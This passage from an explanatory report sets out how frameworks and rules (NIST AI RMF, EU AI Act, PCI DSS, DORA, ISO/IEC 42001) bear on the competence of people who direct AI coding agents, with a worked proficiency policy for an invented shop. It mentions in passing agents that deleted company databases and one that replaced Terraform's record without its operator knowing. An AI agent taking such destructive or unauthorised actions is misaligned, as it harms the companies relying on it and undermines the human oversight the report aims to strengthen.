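| Evaluate whether operators and users understand where content came from | Ask which parts of a change the agent wrote and where it found any new software package |
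| Add digital content transparency to existing training | Teach staff to record the agent's part in each change |
| Develop certification programmes for managing generative AI risks and interpreting the origin of content, suited to the industry and context | Certify operators for payments work specifically |
| Separate tests of people's proficiency from tests of the AI's capabilities | Find out what the operator can diagnose with the agent switched off |
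| Continually track the outcomes of people and AI working together | Record reverts, near misses and incidents by type of change |
| Involve users, practitioners and operators in testing, including crisis scenarios | Rehearse an outage with the people who would handle it |

Half of these actions deal with the origin of content, which matters more for faked images than for code such as a retry loop. The most useful action for coding agents is to separate tests of humans from tests of AI, because a company that certified the novices in Sankaranarayanan's experiment on their finished apps would mostly have measured the AI's ability.

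Under Map 3.5, the company defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight, in line with the policies it set under Govern. NIST suggests identifying which of the system's features need human oversight, evaluating whether the oversight is valid and reliable, and retesting the oversight whenever it changes extensively. In high-stakes settings, NIST considers it vital to evaluate oversight procedures before deployment.

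Many companies would find this harder than requiring an approval. A record that a colleague approved every pull request shows that the process ran, but not that it catches faults.

### Independent assessors under Measure 1.3

Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments of an AI system should involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. The company also consults domain experts, users, outsiders and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". The Playbook adds that a company should check whether its assessors have enough independence, resources and "stature"; a junior tester offers little protection if everyone ignores their objections.

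This provision calls for periodic assessment of the system and doesn't require independent review of each code change. It also fits purchased agents awkwardly. Nobody at the shop developed Claude Code, so on a literal reading every expert there could serve as an internal assessor, including the person who gave the agent its credentials. A more sensible reading treats the agent together with its permissions, instructions and checks as the system, in which case the people who set those up should not be the only ones to assess them.

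### What NIST leaves open and what consultants add

None of these provisions sets a minimum level of seniority, prescribes a test or contains a rule specific to coding agents. The framework has no legal force of its own, although a law or contract can refer to it. A company could meet the wording of Map 3.4 by defining proficiency as having watched a one-hour video, assessing it with a quiz on the video and filing the scores. The Playbook suggests testing under conditions like those of deployment, which is more demanding but also voluntary.

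Consultants' summaries often make the framework sound stricter than it is. RiskTemplate (2026), a website on AI risk programmes, writes that Measure 1.3 "requires" independent experts and domain specialists, particularly for high-risk systems. NIST's text allows internal experts who did not build the system, makes consulting domain experts depend on the company's risk tolerance, and has no separate clause for high-risk systems.

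myctrl.tools' *MAP-3* lists Map 3.4 and the six suggested actions from the Generative AI Profile as its "requirements". It also renames the whole of Map 3 "Operator and Practitioner Proficiency", although NIST's Map 3 is about a system's capabilities, uses, benefits and costs, and operator proficiency is one of its five provisions. Ankura's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* calls the provisions under Measure "controls", a word that auditors normally use for specific safeguards they can test.

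Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026) notes that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule. It also calls the framework the "common spine" that lets one programme meet several regulators' expectations, but this is the consultancy's own view.

Following the stricter readings may still be good practice. Bringing in an independent database expert before an agent works on live payments is sensible whether or not NIST requires it. But a manager who thinks the requirement comes from NIST may buy a standard template and never ask which faults her own operators need to catch.

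### A proficiency policy for the payments service

The invented online shop could use these provisions to decide who may direct an agent on its payments service. The thresholds below are the shop's own and are not prescribed by NIST.

The shop first names one person to own the agent's credentials, another to be on call for rollbacks, and an executive to accept whatever risk remains. It then defines proficiency as the ability to find faults in an agent's changes and to roll back a bad release.

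For the fault-finding test, a colleague plants faults in changes that an agent has written. They include a retry loop with no reference number, a migration that locks the table, a test that passes whatever the code does, and a setting that points to the live database instead of a copy. If the test contains $n$ faults, the pass mark is $c$, and the operator has a chance $d$ of finding each one, her chance of passing is

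$$P = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k} d^k (1-d)^{n-k}$$

The shop first considers planting six faults and requiring operators to find five. An operator who finds 80% of faults in the long run would pass only 66% of the time, and one who finds 50% would pass 11% of the time. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 14, those operators would pass 91% and 6% of the time. The shop therefore chooses the longer test. An operator who caught faults only as often as the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment would usually fail it.

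An operator who rejected every change would find all 20 faults, so the shop mixes in ten sound changes and allows her to reject at most two of them. Someone who tossed a coin for each change would pass both parts about once in 300 attempts. The calculation assumes that the faults are equally hard and that finding one doesn't help with another, which is never quite true. At ten minutes a change, the test takes five hours, and the shop spreads it over two weeks.

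The operator takes the test without AI, and the shop separately records how many of the same faults an automated reviewer finds. Her score may understate what she would catch with AI help, but the shop mainly wants to know what protection is left when the automated reviewer misses something.

For the rollback test, she restores the previous version of the service on a test copy within ten minutes, with the agent switched off. She then lists what the rollback did not undo, such as duplicate charges and a new database column. When the faulty retry code double-charged forty customers in an hour, every ten minutes of delay meant about seven more customers were double-charged.

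The shop then sets oversight by blast radius, in line with NIST's suggestion to define levels of risk tolerance and give each the appropriate oversight. It estimates how many payments a faulty change could affect as

$$B = r \cdot s \cdot t$$

where $r$ is the number of payments an hour, $s$ is the share that the change reaches, and $t$ is the number of hours until someone has noticed the fault and reversed it. The shop takes 6,000 payments an hour. If it sends 1% of them through the new retry code, needs an hour to notice a fault and takes ten minutes to roll back, $B$ is 70. If it sends all of them through, $B$ is 7,000. The migration that locks the table for 50 minutes blocks 5,000.

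| Payments at risk | Example | Who may direct the agent | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correction to a help page | Anyone who has completed the AI risk training | Automated tests and occasional spot checks |
| 1 to 100 | New retry code for 1% of payments | An operator who has passed both tests | One reviewer who knows the payments service |
| More than 100, or any change that could delete data | Migration of the live payments table | An operator who has passed both tests, using an agent without live credentials | A reviewer who knows PostgreSQL, a rehearsal on a full-size copy, and a person to run the command |

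The policy doesn't mention rank. The developer with eight months on the payments service could qualify, while the engineer with fifteen years in video games would have to take the same tests. The weakest part is the estimate of $B$, which could miss a danger like the table lock. The shop therefore automatically assigns any change to a live table's structure to the bottom row.

To test the oversight, a colleague from another team who had no part in setting up the agent adds a few changes with known faults to the real review queue each quarter. She blocks those changes from merging, so that a missed fault can't go live, and reports how many the reviewers caught. The organization also repeats the exercise after adopting a new model or changing the agent's default permissions.

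Finally, the shop records who passed, when and with which faults, along with the agent's version, its permissions and the executive who accepted the remaining risk. For incidents, NIST suggests recording at least the system, the reporter, the date, a description, the impact and the people affected. The shop adds three details missing from that list: the operator's experience, the agent's permissions and who approved the change.

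No study shows that people who pass a test like this cause fewer outages. The shop can look for early signs by comparing test scores with later reverts and near misses, though a small team would need years to collect enough data. The tests could also come to focus on faults the shop already knows about, so it should add each new near miss to them.

### The revision of version 1.0 and NIST's drafts on agents

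NIST is revising version 1.0 but doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December 2026. According to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Despite its title, RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) says that no single document of that name exists. Data Science & Engineering Experts still used version 1.0 when they last reviewed their guide's sources, on 17 October 2026.

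The planned deletions could indirectly affect the provisions on people. Govern 3.2, on human-AI configurations, is in a category whose heading is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Its own wording mentions none of these, so NIST could keep the text and move or renumber it. A company that cites provision numbers in its policies should therefore quote the wording too. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after revising the framework, so the suggested actions may lag behind the framework for a while.

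NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. In April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) published a concept note for it, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. They give the example of an AI agent that responds to cyberattacks on its own within tested limits, and also mention systems that alert human supervisors when conditions get worse. Coding agents are not among the examples, and the note proposes no proficiency standard for people who direct agents. Sheh and Stanley do ask for examples of governance problems and gaps in practical guidance, so companies could raise operator proficiency in response.

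NIST is also drafting "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI systems. It scheduled an update on this work for a workshop in January 2026. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* expected overlays for generative AI and agents in the second half of 2026, but noted that NIST had set no date. The overlays for agents will probably matter most for permissions.

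The same workshop covered a preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which adds AI-specific priorities to the agency's existing Cybersecurity Framework. The profile is voluntary, but the law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that it could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and for plaintiffs who accuse a company of carelessness. It could then affect companies that have not adopted it.

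NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is aimed mainly at technical standards for the agents themselves. Such standards might make it easier to limit what an agent can do or trace who authorised it, but a company would still have to decide how proficient the agent's operator needs to be.

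## Competence and oversight duties in law, standards and sector rules

The NIST framework is voluntary, but some other rules on competence and oversight are binding. In the EU, any company whose staff use a coding agent at work must take some steps to support their understanding of AI. A stronger duty to assign competent overseers begins in December 2027 but probably won't cover most coding agents. Card-payment and banking rules already restrict who can review or approve a change to live software, whether a person or an agent wrote it. None of these binding rules excludes junior staff.

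### A weaker duty on AI literacy

The EU AI Act separates providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended definitions, under which a deployer is any person or organisation using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. If the online shop were in the EU, it would be a deployer of Claude Code, and Anthropic would be the provider. The Act uses "operator" for companies in either role, not for the employee who types the instructions. According to the European Commission, the Act's definition of an AI system already covers AI agents.

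Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI on their behalf. They must consider these people's technical knowledge, experience and training, and the context in which they will use the system, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. EU lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every type of company and was a particular burden on smaller ones.

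The shop could probably comply with a short course on what its agent can access and how people come to over-trust it. Giving the bookkeeper and the developers the same course would be harder to defend, because the duty depends partly on what people already know. Nobody would have to pass a test. AI literacy means understanding AI well enough to use it in an informed way, so the course could leave out table locks, as could NIST's training in AI risk.

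### Competent overseers for high-risk systems

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which are mainly those that could endanger people's safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer has to assign suitable people to do so.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system to the deployer in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to override the system, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias. How much of this a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it.

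A stop button alone wouldn't be enough. Grigorev had already stopped his agent once, but he didn't know it had replaced Terraform's record. If Article 14 applied to coding agents, a provider would have to consider how an operator could notice a change like that before approving the next command.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duty towards overseers, which is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. It doesn't define "necessary" or mention years of experience. A junior who understood the system and could halt it without asking anyone might therefore qualify where a senior who needed a manager's permission did not. The shop's overloaded reviewers arguably lack the necessary support, however competent they are.

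Deployers must also monitor a high-risk system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents. They must retain the logs they control for at least six months. These logs could help an investigator work out what an operator saw before a failure.

The Act's most demanding staffing rule applies to certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. No similar rule applies to software changes.

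None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed Articles 14 and 26, without changing their wording, to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Vendors update coding agents constantly, so the agents may not stay exempt for long.

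### When a coding agent counts as high-risk

Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas. Writing software is not one of those areas, so an agent that a company uses to write retry code for card payments would not normally be high-risk.

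Whether an AI system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Some general-purpose agents could therefore qualify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as suitable for almost anything is high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them.

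On a strict reading, an agent sold as able to do any office task might be classed as high-risk, even at a company that uses it only for code. The company would then need competent overseers even when the agent only corrects a help page. This seems odd, and vendors have a strong incentive to avoid it by clearly excluding high-risk uses. The guidelines are also non-binding. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, writes that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but the Commission does not seem to have done so by early December.

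Annex III covers critical infrastructure only narrowly. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under the draft, an AI system falls into this category only if it is a safety component, it helps manage infrastructure such as electricity, water, road traffic or critical digital services, and authorities have designated the organisation using it as critical under a separate EU law.

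AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre would meet the safety condition, but AI that manages the centre's trouble tickets would not. An agent that resolved those tickets by patching the centre's software would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules too, even though a bad patch could cut off thousands of customers. The European Commission gives the example of a forecasting system whose errors could affect the stability of an electricity grid. The system is not high-risk because its link to the harm is indirect.

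The July amendments may complicate this. They exclude AI used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as automation, convenience and efficiency, but include any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that directly controls live traffic lights would be much more likely to fall under the rules than one that proposes changes for engineers to test.

The AI Act generally classifies systems by type of use and type of harm, not by how widespread the damage could be. An agent that can delete a payments database may not be high-risk under the Act, even if deleting it would cause widespread damage. The agents that deleted the databases of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club would probably not have triggered Article 26, even if it had been in force and the companies had been in the EU.

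### When the software being changed is high-risk

The agent may edit high-risk software without being covered by the high-risk rules itself. Suppose an employer buys an AI system that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use, and a junior developer uses a coding agent to change how it scores them. Writing the change probably doesn't make the agent high-risk. But if the change is a "substantial modification", the employer takes on the provider's obligations for the ranking system, including the duty to design it for human oversight.

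A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the safety and compliance assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Giving an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose has a similar effect. An operator could do this with a twenty-line script that sends applications to a general chatbot and asks it to rank them.

An operator with years of experience who codes fluently may still not know that such a change has legal consequences. A personnel manager who knows the rules on using AI in hiring might recognise the problem sooner than an expert engineer. Employers could help by labelling the code of their high-risk systems and requiring a compliance check before anyone merges a change to it.

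### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can check

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It is voluntary, but customers can require compliance in contracts, and an organisation can pay an independent auditor to certify this.

Its competence clause, 7.2, is broader than Article 26 because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. The organisation has to decide what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, and make sure they have it through education, training or experience. If it tries to fill a gap, for example with a course, it has to evaluate whether that worked. It must keep documents as evidence of competence.

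An auditor can therefore ask the shop for its written criteria for people who direct agents, choose several operators and check their records against the criteria. Suppose a larger company has 40 operators, six of whom have no record, and the auditor picks eight at random. The chance of finding at least one missing record is

$$1 - \binom{34}{8} \Big/ \binom{40}{8} \approx 0.76$$

Sampling is fairly good at finding a careless company but much worse at finding one with complete records and low competence criteria, because the standard doesn't set a pass mark. An auditor could question criteria that plainly don't fit the work, such as a one-hour video for people who migrate payment databases, but would have to base the objection on the company's own risks.

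The results of the shop's fault-finding test would be better evidence than a certificate of attendance. A customer should also check what the ISO certificate covers. An organisation chooses the scope of its management system, and might include the AI product it sells but leave out the coding agents its own developers use.

### Government guidance on agents

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) has published a framework specifically for AI agents, though it is not a law. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the framework as guidance on deploying agents responsibly, and *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, calls it a best-practice guide.

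Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists the framework's four steps for organisations: assessing the risks and limiting agents' powers, keeping humans accountable at critical points, applying technical controls throughout an agent's life, and helping users act responsibly through transparency and training. For the payments service, the critical points presumably include merging a change and running a migration, where a mistake becomes hard to undo.

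The law firms Mayer Brown (2026) and Baker McKenzie (2026) describe the advice on users. Under this advice, organisations should tell users what an agent is authorised to do, what their own responsibilities are and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They should also train users to oversee the agent, and make sure that staff keep their foundational skills as agents take over entry-level tasks. The binding rules don't cover the loss of these skills. The experiments on learning suggest that training to preserve them would have to include some practice without the agent.

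On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, it covers risks from agents' own behaviour as well as threats to them. It applies readily to coding agents, because a summary by the law firm Reed Smith lists writing and editing files among the actions.

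The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for this by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by the AI company TinyFish. A&O Shearman, another law firm, adds that the guidance identifies reduced accountability as a risk and recommends starting with lower-risk tasks. These precautions protect a company regardless of who directs the agent. Starting with low-risk tasks can show whether an agent is reliable, but a company would still need to assess the reliability of its operator.

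### Card-payment rules on review

The rule closest to the online shop's problem is in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Card companies and banks impose the standard by contract on businesses that handle card data or could affect its security. Under requirement 6.2.3.1 of version 4.0.1, anyone who manually reviews a change to custom software before release must not be the code's original author and must know about code-review techniques and secure coding. Management must then review and approve the change.

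PCI DSS was not written with coding agents in mind, and it is unclear who counts as the author under the standard when an agent writes the code. It is safer to treat the operator as an author and have someone else review the change, as Copilot's rules already require.

The rule has other gaps. It applies only to manual code review, and a company can use automated review to look for vulnerabilities instead. It requires reviewers to know about security, so a knowledgeable reviewer could comply fully and still miss a retry loop that charges customers twice. It also doesn't require the manager who approves a release to be able to read the code.

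PCI DSS also requires people who develop custom software to be trained at least every 12 months in software security relevant to their job and programming languages. A bookkeeper who directs an agent to change payment code is presumably developing software, even if she has never written code. A company that lets people outside engineering use agents on payment code should therefore include those people in the training.

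Separate rules on changes require a description of each change and its security impact, tests, approval by an authorised person, and a way to return to a secure state if the change fails. Companies must also keep test environments separate from production and enforce the separation with access controls. A token in a staging environment that can delete a production database, like the one at PocketOS, is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

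### Change management in EU finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. Article 9 requires these companies to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their computer systems in a controlled way. The online shop isn't a financial company, but its European payment processor probably is.

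The more detailed rules in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 require the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. If an operator requests a change and her agent implements it, neither can provide the independent approval. A second AI model under her control probably couldn't provide it either, because she could change the model's instructions.

These rules also cover fallback plans, and they require companies to document and reassess emergency changes afterwards. A junior on call might be most tempted to let an agent fix production directly during an emergency. Before its outage on 5 March, Amazon deployed a change without the required approval. At a bank, doing that would probably breach DORA, whether or not AI had written any of the change.

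DORA requires security awareness and resilience training for all staff and senior managers, at a level suited to their roles, but it doesn't require any particular qualification for approving a change. So an independent approver who doesn't understand databases could still approve a migration that locks a table.

### Competence in safety-critical software

IEC 61508 comes closest to a useful competence rule. It is the general international standard for electronic systems and software that protect people from harm, such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system. It is voluntary, but regulators and customers often expect companies to follow it.

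Under its 2010 edition, people responsible for such a system need training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications relevant to their specific duties, and the company has to document their competence. How much they need depends on factors such as how bad a failure would be, how new the design or method is, whether their past experience is relevant, and how much supervision they will have.

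This handles the differences between operators better than a rule about seniority. Fifteen years of developing video games would count for little on a shutdown system, and a junior could take on limited duties under close supervision. Using a coding agent might raise the level of competence required of everyone, because it is still a new way to design safety software.

An ordinary company would spend a lot of time on paperwork if it documented every developer's competence in this much detail for every task. But it could do so for just the few changes that could delete data or stop payments.

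### Whether any rule limits junior staff

| Rule | Legal force | People covered | Competence demanded | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Binding in the EU now | Staff and others using AI for a company | Support for AI literacy, no guaranteed level | No specific record prescribed |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, high-risk systems only | People assigned to oversee the system | "Necessary" competence, training and authority | System logs for at least six months, no set test for overseers |
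| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | People whose work affects AI performance | Set by the organisation | Documents showing competence |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Organisations using agents, and their users | Training in oversight and foundational skills | None required by law |
| PCI DSS | Contractual | Developers and manual code reviewers | Yearly security training; reviewers must know secure coding | Training records, proof of independent review and management approval |
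| DORA | Binding on EU financial companies | Staff, and those who request, make or approve changes | Training suited to the role, no set level for approvers | Records of changes, tests and approvals |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary, often expected | People responsible for safety-related systems | Relevant to the duties and the risk | Documented competence |

None of the binding rules sets a minimum number of years of experience or prevents a junior from directing a coding agent. Provisions that mention experience, such as those in ISO/IEC 42001 and IEC 61508, treat it as one way to show competence or one factor in judging it. The closest requirement to senior approval is the management sign-off in PCI DSS, but the manager may not be an experienced engineer.

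Some rules could still exclude a junior who lacks the authority to stop a high-risk system, or who knows too little about secure coding to review payment software. An employer could fix either problem by giving her the authority or the training, without waiting for her to become senior.

The rules on payments and finance are much stricter about people working alone. Grigorev's one-person arrangement would not have been acceptable at a bank, despite his years of experience. A first-year developer there could direct the same agent if someone independent approved her changes. A company may have good reasons to bar juniors from using agents on production systems, but that would be its own policy, not a requirement of the AI Act.
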